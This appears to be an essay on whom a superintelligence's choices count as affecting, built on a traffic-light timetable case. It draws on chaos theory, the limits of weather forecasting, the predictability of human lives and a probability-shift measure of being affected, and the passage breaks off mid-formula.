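# Who counts as affected when a superintelligence can foresee the ripple effects of its acts?

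## What does it mean to be affected by an act whose effects reach everyone?

Legislators, town planners and moral philosophers often ask whom a decision affects, because those people may deserve compensation, a hearing or a vote. In practice they count the people for whom the effects are large and easy to see. They leave out ripple effects, the changes an act causes in someone's life through a long chain of small physical and social differences. Nobody blames a city council for ignoring these effects, because nobody can trace them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task, might be able to trace some of them. It would then face the question of whether an act that changes some detail of everyone's life affects everyone in the sense that matters for hearings and votes.

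In an invented case, a superintelligence runs the traffic lights of a city of 1,000,000 people and must choose between a new timetable (A) and the old one (B). Over the coming year 50 people will die on the roads under A and 50 under B, but not the same 50. Anyone who knows only the totals would put each resident's risk at 1 in 20,000 either way. If everyone's exposure were equal and the two lists of victims were independent draws, the lists would share on average 50 × 50 / 1,000,000 = 0.0025 names. So the choice very probably decides whether 100 particular people live through the year, 50 who would die only under A and 50 who would die only under B, though nobody at city hall could name any of them.

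### From a red light to a different day

A driver who stops at a red light on her way home under the old timetable gets through under the new one, and is nine seconds further along. From then on she reaches each point of her route at a different time, and so does everyone who brakes for her, overtakes her or waits at a crossing for her to pass. *Cluelessness* (2016), by the philosopher Hilary Greaves, describes the same spread from a smaller act, in which someone pauses to help an old lady across the road. Both then continue home at different times than they otherwise would have, speeding up or delaying countless others by a few seconds, and all these people have different chance meetings.

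Some of these effects disappear. Two cars that reach the next red light nine seconds apart may leave it together, and by dinner Ana may be exactly where she would have been anyway. But a collision requires two road users to be in the same place at nearly the same moment, so a nine-second difference on a single stretch of road can prevent one crash or lead to another. The timetable shifts traffic in this way all over the city, every day. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) consider a drive to the supermarket for milk in the United States, where about 100 people die in motor crashes each day. They expect the slight disturbance to traffic to cause some deaths in the long run and prevent others, and see no reason to expect more of one than of the other. Much of their argument relies on children who are conceived at an altered moment and grow up to be drivers. Timing alone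 can also cause or prevent deaths among people already on the road, and sooner.

Ana's car also pushes air aside and leaves a warm, swirling wake, which now forms nine seconds early and mixes with the wakes of different cars. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains how such small eddies affect the weather. A low-pressure system on the scale of 1,000 km contains many clouds, and each cloud contains many eddies. The equations of fluid motion couple all these scales, so a difference in the eddies spreads to the clouds and then to the whole system. In *Predictability* (1972), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz estimated that a small difference in the position of single clouds doubles in hours or less. After a day or so it produces appreciable differences in the larger weather pattern, where small differences double about every three days. He called the step from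 clouds to the larger pattern less firmly established than the rest. *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) fills in part of that step. It describes three stages of growth, starting with the heat that rising moist air releases and ending with the large-scale flow itself amplifying the differences.

Within weeks, then, the weather under A differs from the weather under B. A storm that would have crossed Ireland on a Tuesday comes on Thursday, or never forms. A roofer there stays at home, a ferry sails late, and a girl who would have taken the bus gets a lift. None of these people has heard of the city. Travellers also carry the effects across the equator every day, though Lorenz thought a disturbance in the air might be unable to cross it. A woman who misses her flight to Johannesburg because her taxi caught a red light changes what happens there by arriving later.

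### Why small differences grow

Chaos, or sensitive dependence, means that tiny differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially until they are large. National Geographic's *The butterfly effect is a real phenomenon* (Campbell, 2025) describes how Lorenz encountered it in 1961. He re-ran a weather program after rounding one of its dozen variables from .506127 to .506, a change of about one part in 4,000, and got a dramatically different forecast.

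In the simplest case, a difference of starting size d grows to d × 2^(t/T) after a time t, where T is the doubling time. A difference a thousand times smaller therefore needs only about ten more doublings to reach the same size (2^10 = 1,024), which takes about ten hours if each doubling takes an hour. In the atmosphere the delay may be even shorter, since smaller disturbances grow faster at first, as *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) notes. The growth levels off once the two versions of the weather differ about as much as two states of the atmosphere picked at random. By then a forecaster has passed the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of a chaotic system is no better than its long-run statistics.

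None of this makes storms or crashes more common. Lorenz proposed that minuscule disturbances leave the frequency of tornadoes alone and at most change the sequence in which they occur. Park, in *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, works out why. Chaos pulls two individual histories apart, but it also stirs any range of possible starting states, as water stirs a drop of ink, until they are spread evenly over everything the system can do. Whether or not a butterfly flaps its wings, the chance of a tornado at a sufficiently distant date is practically the same:

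P(tornado | flap) ≈ P(tornado | no flap) ≈ P(tornado)

Yet it can also be true that one actual tornado would not have occurred without the flap. In Park's image, a change in the distant past re-rolls the dice for the present. The traffic case has the same structure. Ben, a resident, has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying under either A or B, but he may still die under A when he would have lived under B. The total can therefore stay at 50 even though different people die under A than under B.

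Park assumes determinism, the view that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that follows. Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, asks what follows if many events are genuinely random instead. If you put the three of diamonds on top of a deck before a fair shuffle, the odds of drawing any given card afterwards don't change. On this view, ordinary acts barely change the broad shape of the future, even where they alter its details. There might also be no fact about which 50 people would have died under the timetable that the superintelligence rejected, only chances. It is unclear which view is right. The traffic case stipulates two definite lists, which makes the ripple effects harder to dismiss.

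### Do the ripples die out?

In 1973 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart compared the remote consequences of an act to the ripples from a stone dropped into a pond, which flatten as they spread. G. E. Moore had suggested in 1903, with some hesitation, that after enough time an act leaves only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area". Greaves, who quotes both, finds the comparison implausible. A delay of seconds can change which child a couple conceives, and everything that child goes on to do is not trifling. She adds that the point does not depend on examples about conception. Ben's death also illustrates it, because his death may be many causal steps from the traffic light but is as large an effect as a death right next to it.

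Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, make a physical version of the objection, that a butterfly in Brazil cannot cause a tornado in Texas because molecular friction dissipates motion at so small a scale. They have a point about the early stages. Valadão, Cencini and colleagues (2026), in *Growth of small localized perturbations in Surface Quasi-Geostrophic turbulence*, compared pairs of runs of a simplified model of atmospheric turbulence, identical except for a tiny local disturbance in one. The difference between the runs shrank at first, as friction in the model wore the disturbance down, and then grew exponentially. Disturbances that began inside a vortex usually stayed trapped for longer. Smaller disturbances also took longer to recover, but the delay increased only logarithmically, with each halving of the width adding roughly the same amount of time.

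This does not settle the dispute, because in the model's equations a difference can shrink without ever reaching zero, so something is always left to grow. In real air, a fading disturbance ends up among the random jostling of molecules, and Valadão and colleagues leave open whether it survives there. There is some reason to think it could. *Spontaneous stochasticity amplifies even thermal noise to the largest scales of turbulence* (Bandak, Mailybaev and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in a simplified model, the jostling itself grows into differences in the largest motions of the flow. If real air behaves likewise, a wake that has decayed into heat has still left molecules moving differently, and those small differences can grow into large ones. Nobody can check this by direct experiment because, as Lorenz pointed out, whoever disturbs the atmosphere never sees what it would have done undisturbed.

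This matters less for a city's traffic, because cars are much bigger than butterflies and effects that pass from person to person don't travel through the air. MacAskill and Mogensen call chaos theory a "red herring" in this debate, since non-chaotic systems can also be sensitive to small changes, and chaotic ones often keep a stable large-scale order. The choice of timetable seems very likely to alter some detail in the life of every person on Earth, though nobody has measured this. The claim that it decides who dies on the city's roads depends only on what happens on those roads.

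### Different details, better or worse lives, and a say

Even if the timetable's effects do reach everyone, saying that it "affects everyone" could mean any of three things. The evidence so far supports some of them much more strongly than others.

She may mean only that a person is causally affected, which is to say that some detail of that person's life differs between one option and another. The Irish roofer is affected in this sense, and so is a man in Osaka whose tea cools in a slightly different draught.

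Being affected may mean that one's life goes better or worse. That requires a person to have an interest, something whose faring well or badly makes her better or worse off. It also requires a baseline to compare the outcome with. A roofer who loses Thursday's work instead of Tuesday's may be no better or worse off, while Ben loses everything under A if the baseline is B. Whether A makes anyone worse off also depends on when one asks. Ex ante, judged by people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, A makes nobody in the city worse off, because everyone faces the same 1 in 20,000 risk. Ex post, judged by how people in fact fare, A kills 50 people and saves 50 others. Nye (2014) argues in *Chaos and Constraints* that no way of staying alive avoids such effects, because even a hermit who tends his garden and otherwise lies curled up will, over millions of small movements, leave some people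 dead who would have lived and, on average, about as many alive who would have died.

Or she may mean that everyone has a claim on the decision. Being made worse off by a decision is not enough to give someone a claim on it. A woman who turns down a marriage proposal may make her suitor miserable for years, but he still gets no vote on her answer. People can also have a claim without being made worse off. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult without asking wrongs her even if the operation does her good. Susanne Burri, in a thesis on permissible harm, also separates the question of why death can be bad for the person who dies from the question of why each person should have primary say over what others may do to her, although she traces both to a person's capacity to shape her life by her own ideas of the good. Proving that the timetable changes the weather in Ireland would therefore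 not make the roofer's right to a vote any less doubtful.

### Why a superintelligence would need a boundary

A city council planning a road junction can consult the people who live nearby without deciding who else counts as affected, because it can't foresee the effects on everyone else. A superintelligence that followed the council's instructions could also leave that question open. The problem is harder for a sovereign AI, a superintelligence that acts on its own authority toward a goal drawn from the people it serves, rather than on instructions. Nobody would tell it whose objections count, so its designers would have to build the answer into its goal.

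Suppose the superintelligence's designers want it to defer to people. They might adopt the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Or they might give each person a self-regarding veto, a right to block a decision only so far as it concerns herself. Both rules need an affected set, the people a rule treats as affected by a given act. If that set includes everyone who is causally affected, a farmer in Peru gets a vote on a traffic light, and a veto meant only for a person's own affairs lets her block decisions about anyone's. Keeping the old timetable, option B, doesn't avoid this problem, because it has ripple effects too and, compared with option A, kills 50 people.

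A narrower set would include only people who are foreseeably affected, meaning that their prospects, given what the decision-maker knows, differ between the options by more than a fixed threshold. If the council decides, this set is empty, because as far as it knows every resident's risk is the same under both timetables. If the decision-maker is a system that can foresee even a few of the crashes, Ben might be in the set. The difference comes only from what the decision-maker knows, since the timetables and their victims are the same in both cases.

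People who do not yet exist raise a different problem. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act that alters 700,000 person-days in any way has probably changed which child somebody conceives. A timetable for 1,000,000 residents could alter that many on its first day. A person born only because of A cannot complain that B would have been better for her, because under B she would never have lived. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. It does not arise for the roughly eight billion people already alive when the superintelligence chooses, including Ben, because each of them has a life under A to compare with a life under B.

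## How far ahead could a superintelligence foresee the ripples of its acts?

Any forecaster starts from measurements that are slightly wrong, and in a chaotic system these errors grow in the same way as ripple effects. If the error starts at size e and doubles every d days, and the forecaster can tolerate an error of size E, the forecast lasts for a time

T = d × log2(E / e)

Suppose that errors in wind speed double every two days, and that a forecaster starts with an error of 0.5 metres per second and can tolerate an error of 8. Her error can double four times (to 1, 2, 4 and 8), so her forecast lasts eight days. A superintelligence with instruments a million times more accurate could forecast about 40 days further, because its error could double about 20 more times (2^20 is roughly a million). Another millionfold improvement would add only another 40 days. To forecast the wind a year ahead,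 it would have to start with an error about 10^55 times smaller than the one it could tolerate. Air consists of molecules that move at random, so the wind at a given spot doesn't have a speed defined anywhere near that precisely.

A superintelligence could still infer more from the same observations and make fewer mistakes in its calculations. But it couldn't work out the position of a gust that left no trace in its data.

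### Why the atmosphere is worse than the formula

The formula uses a single doubling time for errors of every size, but in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster. In 1969 Lorenz worked out how this affects forecasts.

If a superintelligence knew everything about the air down to eddies of a certain width and nothing about smaller ones, errors in the smallest eddies would spoil its forecast of eddies twice as wide, then of the next size up, and so on up to whole storms. Its forecast of the storms would last as long as all these steps combined. Sensors that detect eddies half as wide would lengthen the forecast by only one step, shorter than any of the others.

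Leung, Leutbecher and colleagues (2019), in *Atmospheric predictability*, show how much shorter. They assume that the time a step takes depends only on the wavenumber k, which is larger for smaller eddies, and on E(k), the kinetic energy of the air at that wavenumber. Only one combination of the two has the units of time:

t ∼ (k³E(k))^(−1/2)

In motions smaller than about 400 km, the atmosphere's energy falls off roughly as k^(−5/3), which makes t proportional to k^(−2/3). Halving the width of an eddy doubles k and so multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. The steps then add up to

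1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7

times the longest step, however many steps there are. If the longest step took five days, the whole series would take about 13.5 days. The ten longest steps, which might run from 10,000 km down to about 10 km, would account for all but three hours of that. So a superintelligence that put a perfect sensor in every cubic millimetre of air would gain three hours over one that could see nothing smaller than 10 km. These figures only illustrate the argument, because above 400 km the energy falls off more steeply and the steps shrink more slowly. Lorenz's own estimate for the largest patterns was slightly over two weeks. For a single cumulus cloud it was about an hour.

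The 2014 paper *The real butterfly effect* uses that name only for this finite limit, as distinct from ordinary sensitive dependence, in which reducing the starting error enough always allows a longer forecast. Whether the limit is real is partly an open mathematical question. Palmer notes that nobody has proved it for the three-dimensional equations of fluid motion. For the two-dimensional equations, mathematicians have proved that a forecast can last as long as anyone likes if the starting error is small enough. Leung and colleagues reconcile that proof with Lorenz's account by pointing out that the proof relies on friction, which smooths out the smallest motions. Until a forecaster can observe motions that small, the forecast behaves as Lorenz described.

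In practice, the proof would help a superintelligence very little. Once it could observe the smallest eddies that friction allows, the simple formula would apply again, but with the time errors take to double in those eddies. If that were a tenth of a second, a millionfold improvement in measurement would extend the forecast by about two seconds.

Lorenz's theory has been better received than the model he based it on. His equations describe two-dimensional flow, which doesn't produce the energy spectrum he assumed. In *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, Rotunno and Snyder (2008) used equations that do produce the spectrum, and errors still spread from small scales to larger ones in much the same way. But *Long range predictability of atmospheric flows* (2001) argues, from another set of two-dimensional equations, that interactions among many small motions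 can make the large ones easier to predict. On balance, Lorenz's picture seems more likely to be right for atmospheric motions at scales below 400 km, where the measured spectrum has the shape his argument requires.

### How long weather forecasts last

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that the theory guarantees that predictability decays but doesn't give the rate. To find the rate, meteorologists run a weather model at least twice from almost identical starting states and measure how long the runs take to reach the prediction horizon.

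In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran the most detailed experiment of this kind from before the AI weather models. They used the European forecasting centre's operational model, which divides the globe into cells about 9 km across, and ran ten slightly different 20-day forecasts from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. In one set, the starting states differed by the uncertainty that today's measurements leave, and in the other by a tenth of that. They also ran one pair of forecasts on an American model with 3 km cells.

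Forecasts of a particular day's weather in the middle latitudes are now useful up to about ten days ahead, compared with seven some thirty years ago. Cutting the error in the starting conditions tenfold extended this by as much as five days, but by much less for small features such as thunderstorms. By day 15, even forecasts that began nearly identical had little in common. Northern Europe had a severe cold spell in early January 2016, but one of these forecasts gave it slightly mild weather and put the extreme cold over the United States.

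These runs assume a perfect model and cover two short periods, so the 15-day figure is rough. But it agrees fairly well with Lorenz's estimate and with other simulations that put the limit at about 17 days in the middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics.

Durran and Gingrich (2014) argue in *Atmospheric Predictability* that small errors in measuring large weather systems can harm a forecast as much as missing the butterflies. In their version of Lorenz's model, an error of a given absolute size does about the same damage at any scale. Large motions contain far more energy than small ones, so a tiny percentage error in the position of a jet stream can do as much harm as complete ignorance of the smallest eddies. They found a similar pattern in forecasts of two winter storms on the American east coast, where the errors were largest in the largest motions from the start. A superintelligence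 would therefore have to measure large patterns with extraordinary precision as well as fill the sky with sensors.

### Do AI weather models see further?

Since about 2022, neural networks trained on about forty years of past weather have matched or beaten the best conventional models at forecasts of up to about ten days, using a tiny fraction of the computing power. Their success could be early evidence that a smarter forecaster can get past the old limits.

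Selz and Craig tested this in 2023, in *Can artificial intelligence-based weather prediction models simulate the butterfly effect?* As Palmer describes the experiment, they took two starting states that differed by a realistic measurement error, then divided the difference by 1,000. In a conventional model, the tiny difference grew explosively because the smallest motions amplified it first. Pangu-Weather, an AI model, did not show this rapid early growth. It was still chaotic, but its errors doubled in about a day however small they were. Taken at face value, this would mean that measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by ten days, a much larger gain than in a conventional model.

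*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* compares four newer AI weather models that generate many possible forecasts at once. It uses 50 five-day forecasts from each model, all starting on the same date in June 2021. In all four, errors moved from small scales to large ones, as they should. But in NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with a neural network, the differences between forecasts at a scale of 400 km started out more than ten times too weak and stayed too weak. In the other three, differences at that scale were already as large as they could get at the start, so the experiment couldn't show whether smaller ones would have grown properly.

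Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The training data leave out small, fast motions, so the networks learn the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather without inheriting their rapidly growing errors. To test this, they trained 12 networks of identical design on a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals forecast well and lacked the butterfly effect, while those trained on the full data showed rapid error growth much like the real one and forecast the slow variables about seven times worse. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time stayed useful for 9.3 days, compared with only 2.0 days for the 1-hour version, which came closer to showing the butterfly effect.

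Vonich and Hakim (2025) make the boldest claim for a longer horizon in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They ran GraphCast, another AI model, from 732 starting times spread through 2020. They compared each forecast with the weather that followed, calculated how small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and ran the forecast again. After many rounds, the error at ten days had fallen by 86 percent on average. In a subset of 61 cases that they fitted over longer periods, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill up to day 33.

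No one can use this method to forecast the weather a month ahead, because finding the right starting state requires data on that month's weather. The result might still mean that the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought, given good enough measurements. Vonich and Hakim lean towards that reading and suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather patterns. But when they gave their improved starting states to Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast, so much of the adjustment must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. GraphCast also uses grid cells about 100 km wide and lacks the rapid growth of small-scale errors that the two-week limit depends on, so it is poorly suited to showing that this growth doesn't matter. The result makes a limit of about two weeks somewhat less certain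 for the largest weather patterns but has no bearing on clouds or gusts.

### Foreseeing the weather and foreseeing one's own effect on it

To know what the new timetable does to the weather in Ireland, a superintelligence must know what the weather would be under A and under B. Even an excellent forecast may not show the difference between the two. An AI model that leaves out small motions could correctly predict next Thursday's storm but be unable to represent the effect of a car's wake.

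A version of the horizon formula shows what the task requires. Say that the act disturbs the world by an amount r at the start, while the forecaster's ignorance of everything else has size e, and that both double every d days. The ripple becomes large enough to matter, at size E, after d × log2(E / r). The forecast fails after d × log2(E / e). Between these two moments there is a period in which the ripple is large and the superintelligence can still see where it leads. Its length is

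W = d × log2(r / e)

If the superintelligence's ignorance is a thousand times smaller than the disturbance, its forecast holds for about ten doubling times after the ripple has grown large enough to matter. If its ignorance is larger than the disturbance, W is negative, and the forecast fails before the ripple grows that large.

This probably rules out foreseeing the timetable's effect on the weather. The initial disturbance is a set of wakes that form a few seconds earlier or later. To trace their effect to a changed storm, the superintelligence would need to know the rest of the air to within less than that disturbance, including the effects of every other car, chimney, flock of starlings and wave on the open sea. It could be sure that the Irish weather in six weeks will differ between A and B, but it couldn't predict whether the change would give the roofer a dry Thursday.

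The roads are different because the disturbance there is large compared with a good observer's measurement error. Ana's car is nine seconds further along, and cameras and phones might locate every vehicle in the city to within a tenth of a second. The disturbance is therefore 90 times the error, so the error could double about six and a half times before matching it. Nobody has measured how quickly this kind of error doubles, but if it took ten minutes, the superintelligence could foresee particular near-misses for roughly an hour. Red lights would sometimes lengthen this period by bringing cars that had drifted apart back together. Drivers would shorten it by doing new things that the starting measurements don't capture, such as stopping for petrol or reading a text message.

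### Can anyone predict what people will do?

How soon drivers spoil the forecast depends on how predictable people are. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos in the brain limits how well even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory could predict them. Quantum mechanics makes perfect measurement impossible, so some uncertainty about atoms always remains, and chaos can quickly amplify it to a visible size. Single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically. If the amplification continues from atoms up to decisions, some of those decisions are unpredictable at any level of intelligence. Heninger and Johnson think some important aspects of human behaviour are probably unpredictable for this reason, which would make people harder to manipulate.

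The weak point is the step from neurons to behaviour. Each of these kinds of neuron can also behave non-chaotically, and the paper leaves open whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic or whether the chain breaks somewhere in the middle. Much behaviour corrects itself. The neurons that move Ana's foot may fire a little differently every time she brakes, but her foot still reaches the pedal. An alarm clock wakes her at seven however she slept. These corrections make her day fairly predictable overall, but they don't determine exactly when she glances at her phone, and whether she has a collision can depend on that.

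Several readers who replied to the post thought it proved less than its title suggests. One complained that it confuses the claim that a superintelligence can't know everything with the claim that it can't be much more capable than people. An AI that could do the work of ten trillion clever humans would not be omniscient, but it would be vastly more capable than anyone alive. The same reader thought it crazy to expect anyone to forecast a particular person's exact thoughts days ahead. Another pointed out that people already manipulate each other very successfully without knowing anything about neurons. These replies seem right about power, but they leave the limit on foresight roughly unchanged, and a superintelligence would need foresight to know whom its timetable will kill.

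A contest called the Fragile Families Challenge tested how well researchers could predict life outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes how 160 teams received data on several thousand American families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering each child from birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in grades and hardship and about a twentieth in the other outcomes, barely beating a simple model with four variables.

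Richer data can improve some predictions. Savcisens and colleagues trained a neural network on Danish records of people's jobs, incomes and medical visits (*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, 2023). It predicted more accurately than existing methods which middle-aged people would die within four years, but it still gave only a probability for each person. Lundberg and colleagues returned to the American study and interviewed 40 of its families (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They concluded that researchers should expect many life outcomes to remain unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

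None of this shows a limit on what a superintelligence could predict. Surveys every few years miss most of what happens to a child, and a system that watched continuously would know far more. But even a perfect score on these tests would leave the timetable question open, because the tests only measure predictions of how someone's life will turn out. The superintelligence has to know how that life would differ between A and B. It could learn from medical records that Ben is likely to die this year without learning anything about how a traffic light affects his chances.

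### Steering instead of predicting

Sensitive dependence makes a system hard to predict, but it also means that very small pushes can redirect it. One reply to Heninger and Johnson calls chaotic systems "steerable" for this reason. Another uses their example of pinball. A good player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but she can keep it where her flippers can reach it.

In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) gave this idea a mathematical form. A chaotic system often passes close to a regular cycle that it would repeat forever if it landed on it exactly. It always misses slightly, and the miss grows until the system moves away from the cycle. In their method, a controller waits until the system comes near such a cycle, measures the miss, and slightly adjusts a setting so that the next pass lands closer. The controller repeats this on every pass. Because it acts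 while the miss is still small, its adjustments can be small too.

Suppose that a drone's position error doubles every minute and that its sensors are accurate to one millimetre. With no corrections, the error grows to about a metre after ten minutes. If the controller measures and corrects the position once a minute, it never has to forecast more than a minute ahead, and the error never exceeds two millimetres because each correction brings it back to one, however long the flight lasts.

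A superintelligence's ability to steer events as they unfold is a serious objection to any argument that chaos would leave it helpless. To prevent a near-collision between Ben and a van in June, it only needs to be watching a few seconds before and hold the van at a red light. It doesn't need to have foreseen the event in January. It can also know some distant facts because it intends to bring them about, just as someone with a thermostat knows how warm her house will be next month. Whether such steering would be a remedy for the people at risk is a further question.

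To steer a chaotic system, the controller has to keep observing it, act well within the doubling time, and know what its pushes will do. A commenter on the post added that the system can no longer be controlled once the controller loses contact with it, and suggested that a person who feared such influence could clear her mind on a nature retreat. Another problem raised in the discussion is that other agents are steering too. A superintelligence can control where traffic stops more easily than where the drivers want to go. A driver who checks her surroundings several times a second can cancel out a push that comes once a minute, and someone who decides by flipping a coin is even harder to guide.

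Steering also sets off new ripples. If the red light saves Ben, everybody behind the van arrives later than they would have. The superintelligence can correct for each new danger it sees, but each correction changes details of other people's lives that it can't follow. Steering therefore lets it foresee the outcome it holds in place, but not most of what the steering causes.

### Which ripples could it foresee?

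A superintelligence that can no longer forecast particular events may still be able to forecast how often they happen, as with the 50 deaths under either timetable. Forecasters also work between these extremes, by running many forecasts from slightly different starting states and counting how often each outcome occurs. Palmer describes weather centres that typically run 50 forecasts. The atmosphere is more predictable when the forecasts stay close together than when they scatter, so the horizon varies from day to day. Relief agencies now use these probabilities to send food and medicine before a disaster. A superintelligence could do the same with simulated traffic. As Ben rides towards a particular junction on a particular evening, it might find that he crashes in 1 run out of 200 under A and in 1 out of 10,000 under B. It still wouldn't know that A will kill him, but his risk would no longer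 be the same under both timetables.

Even the frequencies aren't guaranteed. Heninger and Johnson point out that the long-run statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably, and that other systems settle into one of several quite different patterns depending on how they start. A fuel shortage or an epidemic could make 50 the wrong number under both timetables. The superintelligence might give a range for the total, but that range would also widen over time.

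A superintelligence could most plausibly foresee ripples that start out larger than its uncertainty about the situation, pass through few unpredictable people and soon reach someone it can observe. On the city's roads, this could mean predicting particular near-misses minutes ahead, perhaps an hour, and shifts in individual risk for somewhat longer. It could predict some effects further ahead when people have regular habits. If A makes Ben's usual bus miss its connection every weekday, the superintelligence can predict months ahead that he'll often get home late, though it can't predict any single evening in detail. It might forecast the weather for ten days to two weeks, or conceivably a month for the largest patterns, while having almost no idea how its traffic lights affect it. For nearly everyone outside the city, and for most people inside it after the first few days, it would know that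 their lives differ between A and B but not whether either is better for them. So at any moment it would identify some people as foreseeably affected, with probabilities attached, and leave out billions of others whose lives the choice also changes.

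## Why does better foresight enlarge the set of people affected?

To decide whom the timetable foreseeably affects, a superintelligence must compare the probabilities of the various ways each person's life could go if it chooses A with those probabilities if it chooses B.

Let P(x | A, K) be the probability that her life goes in way x under A, given what the decision-maker knows, K. The distance between her two prospects is

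D(K) = ½ × Σ |P(x | A, K) − P(x | B, K)|

where the sum runs over all the ways her life could go. Shiller uses the same measure and calls it a "probability shift". If Ben's bus has an 80 percent chance of being on time under B and a 50 percent chance under A, the chance of "on time" differs by 0.3, the chance of "late" also differs by 0.3, and half the sum is 0.3. D is 0 when the two prospects are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. A person is foreseeably affected if her D is above a threshold, such as 0.01, and the affected set contains everyone whose D is above it.

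The size of the set depends on how finely one describes a life. If determinism is true, a decision-maker with complete knowledge knows the exact life each person will have under A and under B, so D is 1 for anyone whose two lives differ at all. The man in Osaka whose tea cools in a different draught scores 1, and so does Ben if he dies under only one of the timetables. At this level of detail, the affected set grows with foresight from almost nobody to everyone. (It doesn't start at nobody, because even city hall knows who lives beside the lights it is about to change.)

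A coarser description can lower D but never raise it, because it ignores differences between the outcomes it lumps together. In Shiller's example, an act that moves tons of dust without changing any country's politics may cause a large shift under a physical description of the future and hardly any under a political one. If the description has only two entries, "dies on the city's roads this year" and "does not", D for the man in Osaka drops to 0, and Ben's D becomes the difference between his risks of dying under A and B.

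### The same deaths under three forecasts

City hall gives every resident a risk of 0.00005 under both timetables. D is 0 for all of them, so nobody is affected.

Suppose a superintelligence has a partial forecast. It identifies 1,000 people who each have a 5 percent risk of dying under A and none under B, and another 1,000 whose risks are reversed. It still expects 50 deaths under either timetable, since 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. If the threshold for counting as affected is a 1 percent risk, all 2,000 people are affected. Chaos probably rules out a forecast this good for a whole year, but the same arithmetic applies, with smaller numbers, to the next ten minutes.

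A perfect forecast identifies the 50 people who die only under A and the 50 who die only under B. D is 1 for these 100 people and 0 for everyone else. Another 1,900 people, whom the partial forecast had flagged, leave the set because they survive under both A and B.

| Forecast | Affected at a 1% threshold | Affected at a 10% threshold | Sum of D over all residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
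| Partial | 2,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Perfect | 100 | 100 | 100 |

D sums to 100 under both the partial forecast (2,000 people × 0.05) and the perfect one (100 people × 1), but the perfect forecast concentrates that total on fewer people. So when the interest at stake is survival, the affected set can grow and then shrink as foresight improves, even while the set of people whose lives differ in some detail keeps growing. Whether the affected set shrinks depends on the threshold. At 10 percent, nobody counts as affected under the partial forecast, because each person's D is only 0.05, so the set only grows.

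The size of the set is also limited along the way. A person's D for survival can't exceed the sum of her two risks, and the risks of all residents add up to 50 under each timetable, so the D values add up to at most 100. If a forecast keeps to those totals, a 1 percent threshold limits the set to fewer than 10,000 people, because the D values of 10,000 people above the threshold would add up to more than 100. At a threshold of 0.1 percent, the limit is fewer than 100,000.

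Lives can depend on a choice even when the affected set is empty. If a third timetable, C, would kill 40 people instead of the 50 killed under B, and nobody could tell which people, each resident's risk would fall from 0.00005 to 0.00004. That difference of one in 100,000 is far below the threshold, so the choice between B and C would affect nobody on this definition, although ten lives depend on it. The affected set can help to settle who gets a say, but a decision-maker also needs the totals to tell which option is better.

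### Why the total rises while the headcount can fall

Before the partial forecast comes in, Ben has a 1 in 1,000 chance of learning that he faces a 5 percent risk under A only, and the same chance of learning that he faces it under B only. Otherwise, he will learn that he faces no risk from either. His present risk under A is the average over these possibilities, 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.00005, and his risk under B is the same. His D is therefore 0 now, because the two dangerous possibilities cancel. Once he has the forecast, they can no longer cancel, because he will know which, if either, is true. His D will be 0.05 with probability 0.002 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.0001. Multiplied by a million residents, that gives the total of 100.

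The same reasoning works for any forecast. If m stands for a report that the decision-maker might receive before it chooses, then

D(K) ≤ Σ P(m | K) × D(K, m)

The left side is the distance between two averages, and the right side is the average of the distances. Differences in opposite directions cancel on the left but not on the right, so the right side can't be smaller. A decision-maker should therefore never expect more information to reduce the distance between a person's prospects, though a particular piece of information can. For example, if the superintelligence thinks that A will probably send Ben down an icy hill, and then learns that the council has gritted it, Ben's D falls.

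Going from the partial forecast to the perfect one leaves the average unchanged, because no opposing risks are left to cancel out. Once the partial forecast shows that Ben is at risk under A, further information can show that he dies under A or that he is safe, but not that B is more dangerous for him. His D has a 5 percent chance of becoming 1 and a 95 percent chance of becoming 0, which averages to the 0.05 he already had.

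No such rule applies to the headcount. It counts someone just above the threshold the same as someone certain to die, so it falls whenever information turns many moderate risks into a few certainties.

### Rare harms and common ones

Perfect foresight leaves only 100 people in the set because road deaths are rare. Suppose that a share q of the population suffers some harm under either option, and that ripple effects reshuffle the victims completely. The share who suffer it under exactly one of the options is then

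2 × q × (1 − q)

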